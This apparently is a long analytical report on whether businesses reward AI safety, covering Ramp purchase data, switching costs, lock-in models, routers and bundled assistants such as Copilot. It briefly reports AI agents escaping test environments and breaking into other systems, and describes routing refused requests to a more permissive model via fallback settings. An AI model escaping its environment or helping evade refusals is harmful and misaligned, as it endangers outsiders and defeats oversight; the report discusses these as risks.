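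Other explanations for Anthropic's growth were at least as strong. Evans (2026) reports that its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, and he connects the rise with AI agents that write code. Ramp found Anthropic furthest ahead of OpenAI among companies backed by venture capital (66% to 59%) and in the information sector (63% to 54%), where one would expect a good programming tool to sell. Anthropic gained 3.8 points in April, even though Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported frequent outages, usage limits and growing dissatisfaction with Claude's results in the weeks before mid-May.

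Kharazian also concluded that businesses had "shrugged off" the government's designation. That is probably true of the businesses on Ramp, but the designation hardly affected startups with no defence work. A contractor that depends on the Pentagon might have reacted differently, and Ramp's sample probably includes few of those. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that government actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) adds that companies routinely include such warnings, so this one isn't evidence that customers had left.

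### The dropped pledge

On 24 February, days before the dispute with the Pentagon came to a head, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause from its safety framework. Its share of the firms that use Ramp grew faster than ever in the following month, although some companies should have left if they had been paying Anthropic for that kind of commitment.

This is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems. On Ramp, 24.4% of firms were paying Anthropic and about 4% of those cancel each month, so roughly one firm in a hundred would have left Anthropic in March anyway. If the news had doubled the cancellation rate, Anthropic would have lost one more percentage point, which nobody would have noticed in the totals for a month when it gained six. Customers on annual contracts also couldn't have cancelled until renewal.

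Anthropic weakened one commitment to outsiders and defended another in the same week, and monthly figures can't separate buyers' responses to the two. Still, anyone who credits the March gain to Anthropic's ethical reputation has to explain why dropping the pledge did so little visible damage to that reputation. Perhaps buyers had heard about the Pentagon but not about the pledge. In that case they were responding to a stance that made the news, and a lab could earn the same response without better safeguards in its models.

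### The withdrawn models

Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable public model, on 10 June, according to The AI Daily Brief. Two days later the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 and another advanced Anthropic model off the market until 1 July.

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reported that Anthropic's share of paying firms still grew by 1.4 points in June, compared with 2.5 in May, while OpenAI's fell by 0.1. Anthropic's growth slowed again in July, to 1.1 points, even though the models were back on sale all month. The withdrawal could have had a small effect in June, but the slowdown looks more like a market running out of new customers.

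Customers had little to lose from the withdrawal because Fable 5 had been on sale for only two days, too short for companies to build anything important around it, and Anthropic's older models remained available. Even after its return, businesses bought little of it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that in its first month back, Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models.

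In any case, customers who left over the episode would have been worried about continuity, because the government might take away the supplier's products. That worry could drive customers from a careful lab as easily as from a careless one, so their leaving would not show whether they valued safety.

### The escaped agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly questioned both labs about it. Of the four events, this one should have worried buyers most. The direct victims were outsiders, but a company that gives an agent access to its customer database has reason to care whether agents stay where their operators put them.

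Before the autumn, Anthropic had been gaining about a point a month and OpenAI almost nothing. In September, Anthropic gained a quarter of a point and OpenAI gained 1.1 points. In October, Anthropic gained 1.1 points and OpenAI was flat. Kharazian's data show that businesses spent 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens and 2.1% more on OpenAI's in October than in September. In his commentary on these figures, Kharazian discusses prices, customer-service chatbots and new competitors, but not the incidents.

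Both leading labs had made such disclosures, so a worried customer gained nothing by switching between them. Its options were to choose a third supplier, use agents less or accept the risk. SpaceXAI, the lab behind the Grok models, did gain 2.2 points in October and reached 6.3% of firms. Kharazian attributes this to a strong coding product, a popular agent and a large supply of computing power. Some firms may also have wanted a lab that hadn't reported an escape, though SpaceXAI would be an odd choice for a cautious buyer.

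At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled a release of its Astra model over security, and both labs had cut prices in August, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. The cancellation could have reduced OpenAI's sales or reassured its customers, but an index of who paid whom can't show which.

### What a sound test would need

Ramp's data cover enough firms, 85,000, that random error on a share of 44% is only about a third of a percentage point either way. But every event coincided with new models, price changes or other news, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

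A better test would start with a safety incident that affected one lab but not its closest rival, in a period when neither launched a product or changed its prices. The researcher would compare what each customer spent at the two labs before and after the incident, so that new sign-ups don't hide cancellations. Customers billed by the token would be the most informative because they can switch immediately, while those with annual contracts have to wait until renewal. If token-billed customers moved away from the affected lab soon after the incident and the others followed at renewal, it would be hard to explain the losses by anything else.

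Comparing customers with different amounts at stake would also help. After the Pentagon's designation, defence contractors had a reason to leave Anthropic that businesses with no military work didn't. After an agent escapes, banks that give agents access to their systems should react more strongly than firms that only use a chatbot. Part of this comparison is feasible because Ramp already has daily records of token use for some of its customers, but its published index gives only totals.

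Even a clear result would not show a buyer's motive. A bank that dropped a lab after an escape might fear for its own data, for the public, or for its reputation if the newspapers found out. Someone would have to ask the bank, preferably soon after the decision.

### Price

The evidence that buyers respond to price is much clearer. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, Ramp calculated that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 around the start of September. Kharazian reported a further 21% drop in November. The average fell both because labs cut prices and because customers moved work to cheaper models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, compares tokens to interchangeable commodities like salt or wheat.

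Uber spent its annual budget for Claude Code in four months and then capped employees' use, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). Other businesses told Ramp they had set company-wide defaults that steer staff away from the most expensive models because the cheaper standard ones were good enough. The biggest spenders, who account for about 80% of the money going to OpenAI and Anthropic, have been the quickest to slow their spending. Kharazian told Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that "you can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done".

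The labs responded by cutting prices. 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI reduced the price of two of its smaller models by up to 80% in late July, three days after the Chinese lab Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Claude Opus 5.5 then cost customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Anthropic lowered prices by another 20% in November. SaaStr cites an estimate that price cuts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. Its revenue grew by $1.44 billion less that quarter than in the one before, and $600 million is roughly two fifths of that difference.

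Anthropic's customers still pay more per token than OpenAI's. 许 quotes an index of what customers actually pay per million tokens, which stood at $0.83 for Anthropic and $0.45 for OpenAI in the autumn. This 84% difference is not good reason to infer a safety premium, because Anthropic's customers may buy a larger share of expensive models, and two models can need very different numbers of tokens to finish the same job. Anthropic's figure had been above $1.70 in mid-September, so whatever customers valued in Claude did not exempt Anthropic from the price war.

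Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add to the pressure, though so far their effect has been mostly small. Ramp estimates their use from payments to platforms that offer many models. In August, 6.4% of AI-buying firms paid for such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. In June, 93% of the firms using these platforms also paid Anthropic and 86% paid OpenAI. They were buying cheap models for some tasks and keeping the expensive ones for others.

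That may change as the cheap models improve. Ramp already describes open-source models as only a few months behind the leading ones. If a company runs such a model itself, the lab can't monitor it for misuse, so the company saves money partly by putting other people at risk.

### Safety, stance or capability

Capability, mainly at programming, best explains the purchases. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Anthropic's growth began among engineers before the dispute with the Pentagon, and it continued through outages, higher prices and a broken promise about pausing. Firms still spent 69.5% of their model budget on the top models in October, even though cheaper ones are good enough for much of the work.

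Buyers will also pay only so much for capability. Ramp called Fable 5 the best-performing model on the market, but most businesses didn't use it at about $10 per million tokens, twice the price of OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers seem to want the cheapest model that does the job well, and hard jobs have so far kept the labs with expensive models in business.

A visible ethical stance may have helped Anthropic in March. By the highest estimate above, the effect was about three percentage points of Ramp's firms, and the comparison with OpenAI suggests that it could be zero. Kharazian's puzzle is why a more expensive product outsold a comparable one. Programmers' preference for working with Claude Code would explain this just as well as companies' admiration for Anthropic's principles.

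Ramp's purchase data show no sign that buyers reward safety itself, as distinct from a reputation for it, though the data couldn't have revealed a small reward. One percentage point of Ramp's sample is 850 firms, and that many could have chosen Anthropic for its safeguards, or left because of the pledge, without noticeably changing the totals. A premium large enough to pay for months of delay or a large safety staff would be easier to detect, and nothing of that size appears in the index.

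## How integration makes switching costly

A company may stay with an assistant because it likes the product or because leaving would cost too much, and its payments look the same either way. Suppose the insurer with 1,000 staff learns in its second year with an assistant that a rival lab's model is safer. Whether it switches depends partly on how much work it would have to redo.

### Where the cost arises

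*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces switching costs to investments that are specific to the current seller and that the customer would have to repeat for a new one. By that test, most of the work that comes after tidying up the insurer's file permissions creates switching costs. The tidying itself doesn't, because any assistant would need it.

The claims department has spent months adjusting its prompts to one model's behavior. Perhaps that model kept putting medical details into summaries until someone repeated the instruction to leave them out. Another model may need different instructions, and the insurer has to rerun its tests to find out. The tests may need changing too, if engineers wrote them to catch the old model's typical mistakes.

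A harness is the code that feeds a model instructions and controls which tools it can use. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-management company Box, says that when engineers replace the model they built for, "a new model just maybe acts differently". Kus thinks the harness affects results more than the choice among leading models does, so Box tests the two together.

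Some companies also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. That training doesn't carry over to a replacement. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for an agent that helps shoppers find products. This improved accuracy, but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because it would have to repeat the work with every new model.

Connectors to the claims database and the email system may work with only one assistant. A new supplier also has to pass the security review, and the insurer may have to repeat its checks on the model. According to the IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*, changing a model in a regulated industry such as banking can lead to new rounds of validation and audit.

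Staff have also learned how to phrase requests and when to distrust an answer, and the assistant may have stored notes about their preferences and past work. In *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, Nordqvist (2026) includes moving saved conversations, files and workflows among the switching costs for individuals, and staff training among those for businesses.

*The AI boom is following a familiar script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres, argues that these costs compound as a business builds workflows, skills and agents around a single model. If five agents at the insurer all use the same saved instructions for reading a medical report, changing the model means retesting all five.

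How much the insurer loses by switching depends on what it replaces. If it keeps the application and changes only the model inside, staff habits, connectors and stored memory mostly survive, but prompts, tests and fine-tuning may not. If it replaces the whole assistant, it could lose all of them. Dalton Gouws, group IT director at VWG UK, told IBM that his company accepts long-term relationships for applications but deliberately keeps its options open on models.

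### Low prices for new customers, high prices for old ones

Economists studied this kind of market long before AI assistants existed, and a small example shows the standard result. Suppose an assistant costs any lab $20 per user per year to provide, and changing supplier costs the customer $6 per user. The market lasts two years, the labs are identical, and none can commit in advance to its second-year price.

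In the second year, a rival won't offer the customer a price below its unit cost of $20, because there is no third year in which to recover a loss. Switching would cost the customer another $6, so the current supplier can charge up to $26 without losing the sale. In the first year, every lab knows that a customer won now will bring $6 of profit later, so the labs undercut one another until the price reaches $14. In general, with a unit cost of *c* and a switching cost of *s*, new customers pay *c* − *s* and existing customers pay *c* + *s*.

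The customer pays $40 over the two years, which is what the service costs to provide. Klemperer makes the same point about the simplest models, in which the early bargain fully compensates buyers for the later "rip-off". Labs compete fiercely, but almost entirely for customers who have not yet chosen one.

Suppose one lab in the example makes its model safer at no extra cost per user, and buyers value the improvement at $2 per user per year. The other lab's customers could now get a better model for $20, but they would still have to spend $6 on switching. With the $2 benefit subtracted, the offer is equivalent to a price of $24. The other lab keeps its customers by cutting its price from $26 to $24, so the improvement saves them $2 each, but the safer lab earns nothing from them.

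The safer lab does much better with new customers. The other lab can expect only $4 of profit from each customer in the second year, so it won't charge less than $16 in the first. The safer lab can match that $16 and then charge $28, because a customer who left would bear the cost of switching and lose the safety benefit. Buyers who look ahead find the two offers equally good, so the safer lab can win them with a tiny discount. It earns about $4 per user over the two years, the full value that buyers place on its safety.

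Even with integration, a lab can still earn a safety premium from buyers who know about the difference in safety when they first choose. The premium is harder to earn when most customers have already chosen, or when the difference becomes visible only after they have integrated a lab's product into their workflows. This is why it matters whether AI companies are running out of new customers, and Ramp's figures for the summer are a slight sign that they are.

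Real markets usually work less well than the simple model, in which early discounts return all the later profit to customers. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, conclude that switching costs more often raise prices overall, because sellers concentrate on their own customers and stop competing hard for everyone else's. Newcomers can still sell to first-time buyers, but they struggle to grow if they must persuade many customers to leave a rival.

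Contracts could solve part of the problem by fixing future prices and quality, but they rarely cover everything. A lab can profit from locked-in customers by raising the price or by letting the product get worse, and a decline in safety is harder to notice than a higher bill. IBM points out that AI suppliers can change safety controls with little notice. Atonement Licensing's template has a clause requiring notice of such changes, but this would help only if the customer could realistically leave after receiving it.

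The pattern of bargains followed by high prices is clearest where sellers negotiate with each customer separately, as labs do with large companies. Where old and new customers pay the same published price, as with tokens bought at list price, the seller has to compromise between attracting new customers and earning more from existing ones. A company with many locked-in customers then tends to set a higher price than a smaller rival, because it has more to gain from existing customers. Farrell and Klemperer call this the "fat-cat" effect, and it gives smaller sellers a chance to win new buyers.

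Token prices in 2026 don't look like an attempt to exploit locked-in customers. Anthropic cut its prices by 20% in November, which it would have had less reason to do if it were confident that its customers couldn't leave. The cut doesn't prove that margins shrank, because costs may have fallen too. Klemperer found little convincing evidence from real markets on how switching costs affect profits, although the few laboratory experiments suggested an increase.

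### When a safer model isn't worth the move

The figures here are invented to illustrate how the insurer might decide. Moving to the rival's assistant takes 18 engineer-weeks at $4,000 a week, or $72,000. Retraining the 1,000 employees for two hours each at $60 an hour adds $120,000, for a total of $192,000.

With its current model, the insurer faces a 2% chance each year of an incident that costs it $5 million, such as the assistant sending claimants' medical records to strangers. The safer model halves that chance to 1%, which cuts the expected loss from $100,000 to $50,000 a year and saves $150,000 over three years. If the two assistants cost the same, the insurer is $42,000 better off keeping its current one.

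The company's managers could truthfully tell a pollster that security matters a great deal to them, but the company would look indifferent to security in payment data. Fairly small changes to the figures would reverse the decision.

| Change to the example | Cost of switching | Saving from the safer model | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $192,000 | $150,000 | Stay |
| The insurer plans for four years | $192,000 | $200,000 | Switch |
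| An incident would cost $8 million | $192,000 | $240,000 | Switch |
| Managers think the safety claim is only 50% likely to be true | $192,000 | $75,000 | Stay |
| Staff keep the same application and need no retraining | $72,000 | $150,000 | Switch |
| The lab retires the old model, so 12 of the 18 engineer-weeks are unavoidable | $144,000 | $150,000 | Switch, narrowly |
| The insurer hasn't bought an assistant yet | No extra cost | $150,000 | Choose the safer model |

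Retraining makes up more than 60% of the cost, so an application that lets the customer change models while staff keep the same screen would help a safer lab more than any reduction in engineering work could. A rival's safer model also becomes relatively cheap to adopt when a supplier withdraws the current one, because the insurer has to redo much of its testing anyway.

The same barrier protects the current supplier from cheaper rivals. An equally safe assistant would have to save the insurer $64,000 a year, about 27% of its $240,000 seat bill, to justify switching. A rival that was safer and 6% cheaper would just justify it. A lab may therefore find that safety wins customers only when combined with another advantage, and customers may then credit that advantage instead of safety.

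The calculation also leaves out harm to everyone except the insurer. Suppose each incident does another $5 million of harm to people the insurer never compensates. The safer model would then prevent $300,000 of expected harm over three years, far more than the cost of switching. But the insurer counts only its own half of that harm, so it stays with its current model.

### How hard companies find it

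In October, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in software that staff or customers already relied on during the previous 12 months, while keeping the rest of the software. Of those, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering work, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% described it as almost effortless.

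Of the companies that had switched models, 55% got results at least as good as before. The other 45% either had to rework the application because performance fell or went back to their earlier model.

These answers come only from companies that switched, not from those that considered it and gave up, so the figures might understate how hard switching is for the average company. But nearly half of the companies did swap a model within a year, which is more movement than "lock-in" implies.

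The question also covered upgrades to a newer model from the same lab. If upgrading takes roughly as much work as moving to a competitor, the customer has to do that work either way, and only the extra work of moving discourages it from leaving. A lab that releases a new model every few months therefore gives its customers regular occasions to consider competitors.

Between February and April 2026, the IBM Institute for Business Value and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 executives in 17 industries, at organisations with revenues or budgets of $260 million to $92 billion. Of those surveyed, 71% said switching their main AI supplier or model would be difficult. A smaller majority, 57%, said replacing a core model would require either major work to separate it from other systems or a complete rebuild, and 56% said moving core AI systems to another supplier would take at least six months.

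IBM's figure of months and VentureBeat's figure of weeks are compatible, because moving every core system to a new supplier is a much larger task than changing the model in one application. Many of IBM's respondents were also guessing, since they had never switched, and only 9% claimed an excellent understanding of what their AI systems depend on. But experience doesn't seem to make people more optimistic. Among executives whose companies had switched or tried to in the previous two years, 75% called the process difficult. IBM sells software and consulting for managing these dependencies, so it benefits when executives worry about them.

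Together, the two surveys support a moderate version of the claim that integration keeps customers from switching. Integration can delay a switch by months and make small improvements not worth pursuing, and a modest difference in safety might well be one of them. It doesn't stop a company from switching when the gain is large.

### Why consumers leave so easily

Individuals are much less tied to one lab. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used American card payments to follow people who paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the lab, were still paying a year later. Switching increased when labs released major new models. The economists also estimated a model of demand, and found that people were very sensitive to price and cared far more about having some AI service than about which one they had.

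Low retention doesn't always mean customers moved to a rival. Some people stop paying for AI altogether, and as Nordqvist points out, some come back later or pay in a way that doesn't appear in the card data. The study also excludes companies' enterprise accounts.

Suppliers of business software normally keep their customers much longer. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, cites a median annual revenue retention of 91% for these suppliers. He warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, since one measures revenue from all kinds of business software and the other counts people. In January, Ramp saw each lab losing 4% of its business customers per month, which would compound to about 61% retention over a year, between the two figures.

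The gap makes sense given what each customer has to redo. Nearly all of the consumers in the card data paid $30 a month or less. A person who switches types the same question into a different chatbot, reads the answer and rephrases the question if the answer isn't right. The insurer's claims system can't adjust this way. It might need the date in a certain place in every summary, and if a new model writes the date differently, the next program may file the claim under the wrong month. Nobody reads every summary, so engineers have to find such faults before the switch.

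Lock-in varies within one company. Switching the chatbot an employee uses to polish emails is more like switching a consumer's chatbot than replacing the model integrated into a claims system, even though the employer pays for the chatbot.

In a New York Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability*, the economist Jason Furman argues that easy switching forces AI companies to pass their gains on to users. He notes that the standard subscription still costs $20 a month after three years of improvements. He also cites an estimate that the price of performance equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens. His argument fits the consumer evidence well, but it is less informative about a company with a dozen agents built around one model. Such a company might be paying a competitive price per token and still be unable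 to switch quickly.

Consumers may also find it harder to switch. In early 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to people's Gmail, photos, YouTube and search activity. If Gemini's subscribers stay noticeably longer than those of similar assistants without such connections, that would be good evidence that integration itself keeps customers.

### Several suppliers, routers and shared connections

A company can protect itself from lock-in by multihoming, which means using more than one provider at once. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of business leaders, which found that 80.4% of organisations using generative AI used tools built on more than one model, and 38.4% used tools built on four or more. The share using more than one model ranged from 68.8% in manufacturing to 91.2% in technology. Only 47.4% used more than one provider for cloud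 services, which are known to be difficult to switch.

The economists, from Harvard and the consultancy Charles River Associates, interpret this as a deliberate defence against lock-in. It is hard to be sure how common the practice is, because they recruited their 323 participants through the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital research, and only 0.5% of those invited took part, probably the ones most interested in AI.

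Records of actual use show less diversity. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examined which models companies called through Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms using more than one model in a month doubled to about 50% by mid-2025. Most of those firms still sent over 90% of their usage to a single model, which the researchers interpret as experimentation. Azure offered few widely used models besides OpenAI's at the time, so a firm that also bought Claude elsewhere would look more loyal than it was.

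The two findings fit together if most companies have several suppliers but rely on one. IBM's survey suggests this happens because different parts of an organisation choose their own suppliers. That was the most common reason executives gave for having several, while a deliberate wish to reduce risk ranked last. If the insurer's marketing team uses Gemini and its claims team uses Claude, the company is multihoming, but each team may find it just as hard to switch as before.

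A second supplier is still worth something, because it has already passed the security review and signed a contract. In IBM's survey, 72% of respondents said they would accept a 20% increase in costs to keep several suppliers. That increase would add $48,000 a year to the insurer's seat bill, or $144,000 over three years, so the second supplier would have to save most of the cost of one switch to be worthwhile.

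A router lets engineers change the model by editing one setting. OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, can also choose among the companies that host a given model. Demirer and colleagues say it routes requests by price, speed and delay, and argue that such services increase competition by lowering switching costs.

Changing the setting doesn't show whether the application still works. Varun Talwar, a co-founder of the routing company Tetrate, said that some customers no longer care which model they get. Marshall said that before customers reach that point, they try automatic routing with one team and adopt it more widely only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen. Sudhanshu Bist of Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, would let a small model finish a coding exercise that a larger one had started, but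 in a production system he would "probably stick to the existing model".

Shared standards reduce the cost of connectors. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking assistants to data and tools, in late 2024, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it the next year. Without a standard, a company that wants three assistants to reach five internal systems may need 15 separate connectors. With a standard, it needs five, one for each system, and all three assistants can use them. The insurer could then bring in a rival's assistant without rebuilding its link to the claims database, though it would still have to review permissions, rewrite prompts and repeat its tests.

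Klemperer argues that compatibility tends to cancel the advantage of having many existing customers, so large firms often prefer to keep their products incompatible. Anthropic's decision fits this theory, because in 2024 it had far fewer users than OpenAI and more to gain from making switching easy. Anthropic now has more customers to lose. A software vendor that sells an assistant as part of a bundle may also be less eager to let competitors connect on equal terms.

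### Whether easier switching favours safer labs

When switching costs less, whatever the buyer compares has more effect on its choice. If the insurer could switch for free, it would choose the safer model unless the other one was more than $50,000 a year cheaper, about 21% of its seat bill. That would be a large advantage for the safer lab, provided the insurer knew which lab was safer.

Price is much easier to observe than a difference in safety. The insurer sees the price on every invoice, but at the rates in the example it would have a serious incident about once in 50 years with one model and once in 100 with the other. It could never learn the difference from its own experience, so someone would have to collect incidents across hundreds of customers or test the models directly.

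Trying another model on OpenRouter takes almost no effort, yet users don't simply pick the cheapest one. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but accounted for only 25% of tokens in December 2025, down from 45% in August. The researchers suggest that benchmarks may miss real differences in capability, or that users may worry about reputation, privacy or customer support. Privacy is a form of safety for the buyer, so these users could have been paying partly for safety, though the data don't measure how much.

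Customers on OpenRouter switched mostly because of new models. Anthropic, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) each led the market at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February. An earlier paper, *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), found that new models reached a stable level of use within weeks. In such a market, a lab with a safer model could gain customers that quickly and then lose them as quickly to the next release. It would have little time to recover the cost of long testing unless buyers specifically wanted the testing.

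Routers could help safer labs if companies used them to enforce safety requirements. The insurer could allow only models that had passed an independent security test, and could apply that rule to all its applications with one setting. Without such a rule, a router that compares only price and speed will send the work to the cheaper model, even if it is less safe.

Lock-in could help safety in one way, because a careful lab whose customers can't easily leave can spend more on testing before it loses them to a cheaper rival. But it protects a careless lab in the same way. When switching is easy, customers can at least punish a lab by leaving after an incident, and the prospect of losing them might make the lab more careful, though only about harms that customers notice and care about.

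Easy switching between models may increase the risk of harm to outsiders. OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback model that takes over under conditions they define. If a developer made refusal one of those conditions, or wrote a few lines of code to do the same, every request that a stricter model refused would go to a more permissive one. The stricter model's lab would lose the sale, and someone asking for help with a pathogen might still get it.

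## Bundled assistants and who chooses the model

Developers who use OpenRouter can see the available models and their prices. A company whose assistant comes with its office software may never compare models, because the software vendor has already chosen one. The vendor also sets the price that a separate assistant has to beat.

### Winning as the second choice

Suppose a buyer thinks a separate assistant is worth $30 per seat per month and the one bundled with its office suite is worth $22. The separate assistant costs $25, and the bundled one adds $15 to the bill. The buyer would gain $5 per seat from the separate assistant and $7 from the bundled one, so it chooses the bundled one even though it prefers the other.

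Suppose the lab that sells the separate assistant makes its model safer and keeps the price at $25. The buyer changes its mind only if it values the improvement at more than $2 per seat per month, which is $24,000 a year for the insurer with 1,000 staff. If the insurer valued the improvement at $20,000 a year, it would earn the lab nothing. The lab could also win the sale by cutting its price to $22.

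Much depends on whether the buyer can decline the bundled assistant. If the suite's price includes the $15 for it, the buyer pays that amount either way. Using the bundled assistant then gains the buyer the full $22, while buying the separate one as well still gains only $5, assuming staff would use just one. The safety improvement would have to be worth more than $17 per seat to justify buying the separate assistant. A company halfway through an annual contract for the bundled assistant is in the same position until renewal.

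A lab can avoid this contest by selling its model to the suite's vendor. But if the bundled assistant runs on that model, the buyer gets the same safety for $15 and has no reason to pay $25 for it.

### What the suite saves the customer

A bundled assistant is valuable partly because it saves the buyer work. Microsoft's documentation says its own product terms and data protection agreement apply when Copilot uses Claude. Until January 2026, customers who wanted Claude in Copilot had to accept separate terms from Anthropic, so the insurer's lawyers now have one fewer contract to read. Staff sign in with the account they already use for email. The assistant can also draw on the company's files, meetings and chats through a feature called Work IQ. *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot* (rquickenden, 2026) describes this feature as just as important as the choice of model.

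These savings can decide which assistant a buyer chooses when the offers are close. If legal review, security review and connectors for a separate assistant cost the insurer $60,000 (an invented figure), they add $1.67 per seat per month over three years, which is most of the bundle's $2 lead in the example.

Microsoft recently stopped requiring a Microsoft 365 subscription for Copilot, according to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026). A company that keeps its files elsewhere can therefore buy Copilot, though it probably gains less from it. The change applies to both the $30 licence and Copilot Business, a version for smaller companies. Copilot Business costs $21 per user per month, or $18 in the first year for customers who sign up by 31 December, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Business Now Sells Without Microsoft 365* (2026).

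The seat price also covers less than it used to. Everyday use remains in the licence, but Microsoft charges by usage for advanced features such as Cowork, which carries out long tasks across several programs (Asböck, 2026, *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model*). Usage billing has been the default for Copilot Business since 2 November, according to *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026). A buyer who compares only seat prices may underestimate what the bundled assistant will cost once agents do much of the work.

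Google's approach is closer to the $17 case. Workspace customers pay the $2 that Google added for Gemini whether or not their staff use it, so a separate assistant competes with one that costs nothing extra to use.

Bundling can also make the price harder to see. *CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Pricing Disclosure* (Corbeels, 2026) reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority is investigating whether Microsoft misled subscribers when it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 plans and raised prices in January 2025. The investigation concerns what Microsoft told its customers, so the outcome won't settle whether bundling shuts out competitors.

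### Assistants that workers are given

Employees don't always use the assistant their company has bought. PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose*, published in June, draws on an April survey of 2,663 American consumers. Among those who used AI at work, 73% used ChatGPT, 55% Gemini and 47% Copilot. Karen Webster, the chief executive of PYMNTS, argues that Copilot would not be so far behind if IT departments allowed only Copilot.

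PYMNTS also estimated that encountering an assistant at work increases people's personal use of it by ten percentage points for Copilot, nine for Claude and Gemini, and four for ChatGPT, which most people already used at home. Copilot's rate of carryover from work to personal use was highest among baby boomers and older people (79%) and lowest among Mac users and people who consider AI unnecessary for their jobs (in the high 40s). Webster concludes that people use Copilot at home because it came with their software, not because they prefer it.

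Claude's users were the most attached to their assistant, with 81% calling it essential or saying it made them more productive at work, compared with 66% for other models. PYMNTS acknowledges that this may only mean that people who care about productivity seek out Claude.

Copilot could still be the assistant that large companies most often approve, because the survey counts a person with a free ChatGPT account as a ChatGPT user even if their employer pays for Copilot. The survey also doesn't show that workers prefer safer models, since PYMNTS asked how helpful and productive the assistants were. A worker who pastes a claimant's medical file into a personal account may be choosing the better product but giving up the company's data protection.

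Some customers may be content with a bundled assistant because they haven't tried another. Wang and colleagues report that Copilot's net promoter score fell by 48 points, a large drop, among software developers after they tried Cursor, a competing programming tool. The score is the percentage of users who would recommend a product minus the percentage who would discourage others from using it. The developers were comparing how well the tools worked, which they could judge within days, but they couldn't have learned much about safety that way.

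### How Copilot's models change

Copilot originally relied on OpenAI's models. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that it was buggy and bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, who now runs Office and Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, an idea he says was "heresy" at the time. Parekh's *Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’* (2026) recounts this from reporting by The Information.

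Microsoft added Claude to parts of Copilot that September and made it the default in Excel and PowerPoint in May 2026. Two months later, Microsoft made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 the preferred model across Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Copilot Chat and Cowork. IDM's *OpenAI Wins Back the Copilot Default* quotes Microsoft executive Jared Spataro as saying that a new model takes the lead at least every 60 days.

Also in July, Microsoft moved some features in Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, to its own MAI models. It did so to reduce costs, according to *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook* (Sunil, 2026). A flat fee per seat encourages this kind of switch.

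Customers kept the same application throughout. They were locked in to Copilot far more than to any lab, so a lab's model could stop being used on millions of documents without any customer deciding to drop it.

The reasons given for these changes were quality, cost and choice. Microsoft may have checked the models' safety too, but probably as a pass-or-fail requirement. According to its documentation, an outside lab must meet Microsoft's security, privacy and compliance requirements before handling customer data, and Microsoft keeps checking afterwards.

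Copilot users can also select "Auto", which lets a router choose the model for each task. In GitHub Copilot, according to GitHub's documentation, one system tracks which models are available and running well, and another judges how complex the task is. Neither system measures safety, but the customer's policies do limit which models the router can use, so an administrator who distrusts a lab may be able to exclude its models.

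Some tasks use more than one model. Copilot's Researcher agent can have one model write a report and another improve its completeness and structure. If the finished report contains an invented figure, the reader may not know whether the first model made it up or the second failed to catch it.

### What the customer is told

Administrators can find out which labs supply Copilot from Microsoft's published list of the outside companies that process customer data, and customers can subscribe to updates. Employees see a label when Copilot uses Claude. In the programming tool Visual Studio Code, they can hover over an answer to see which model generated it (GitHub, 2025).

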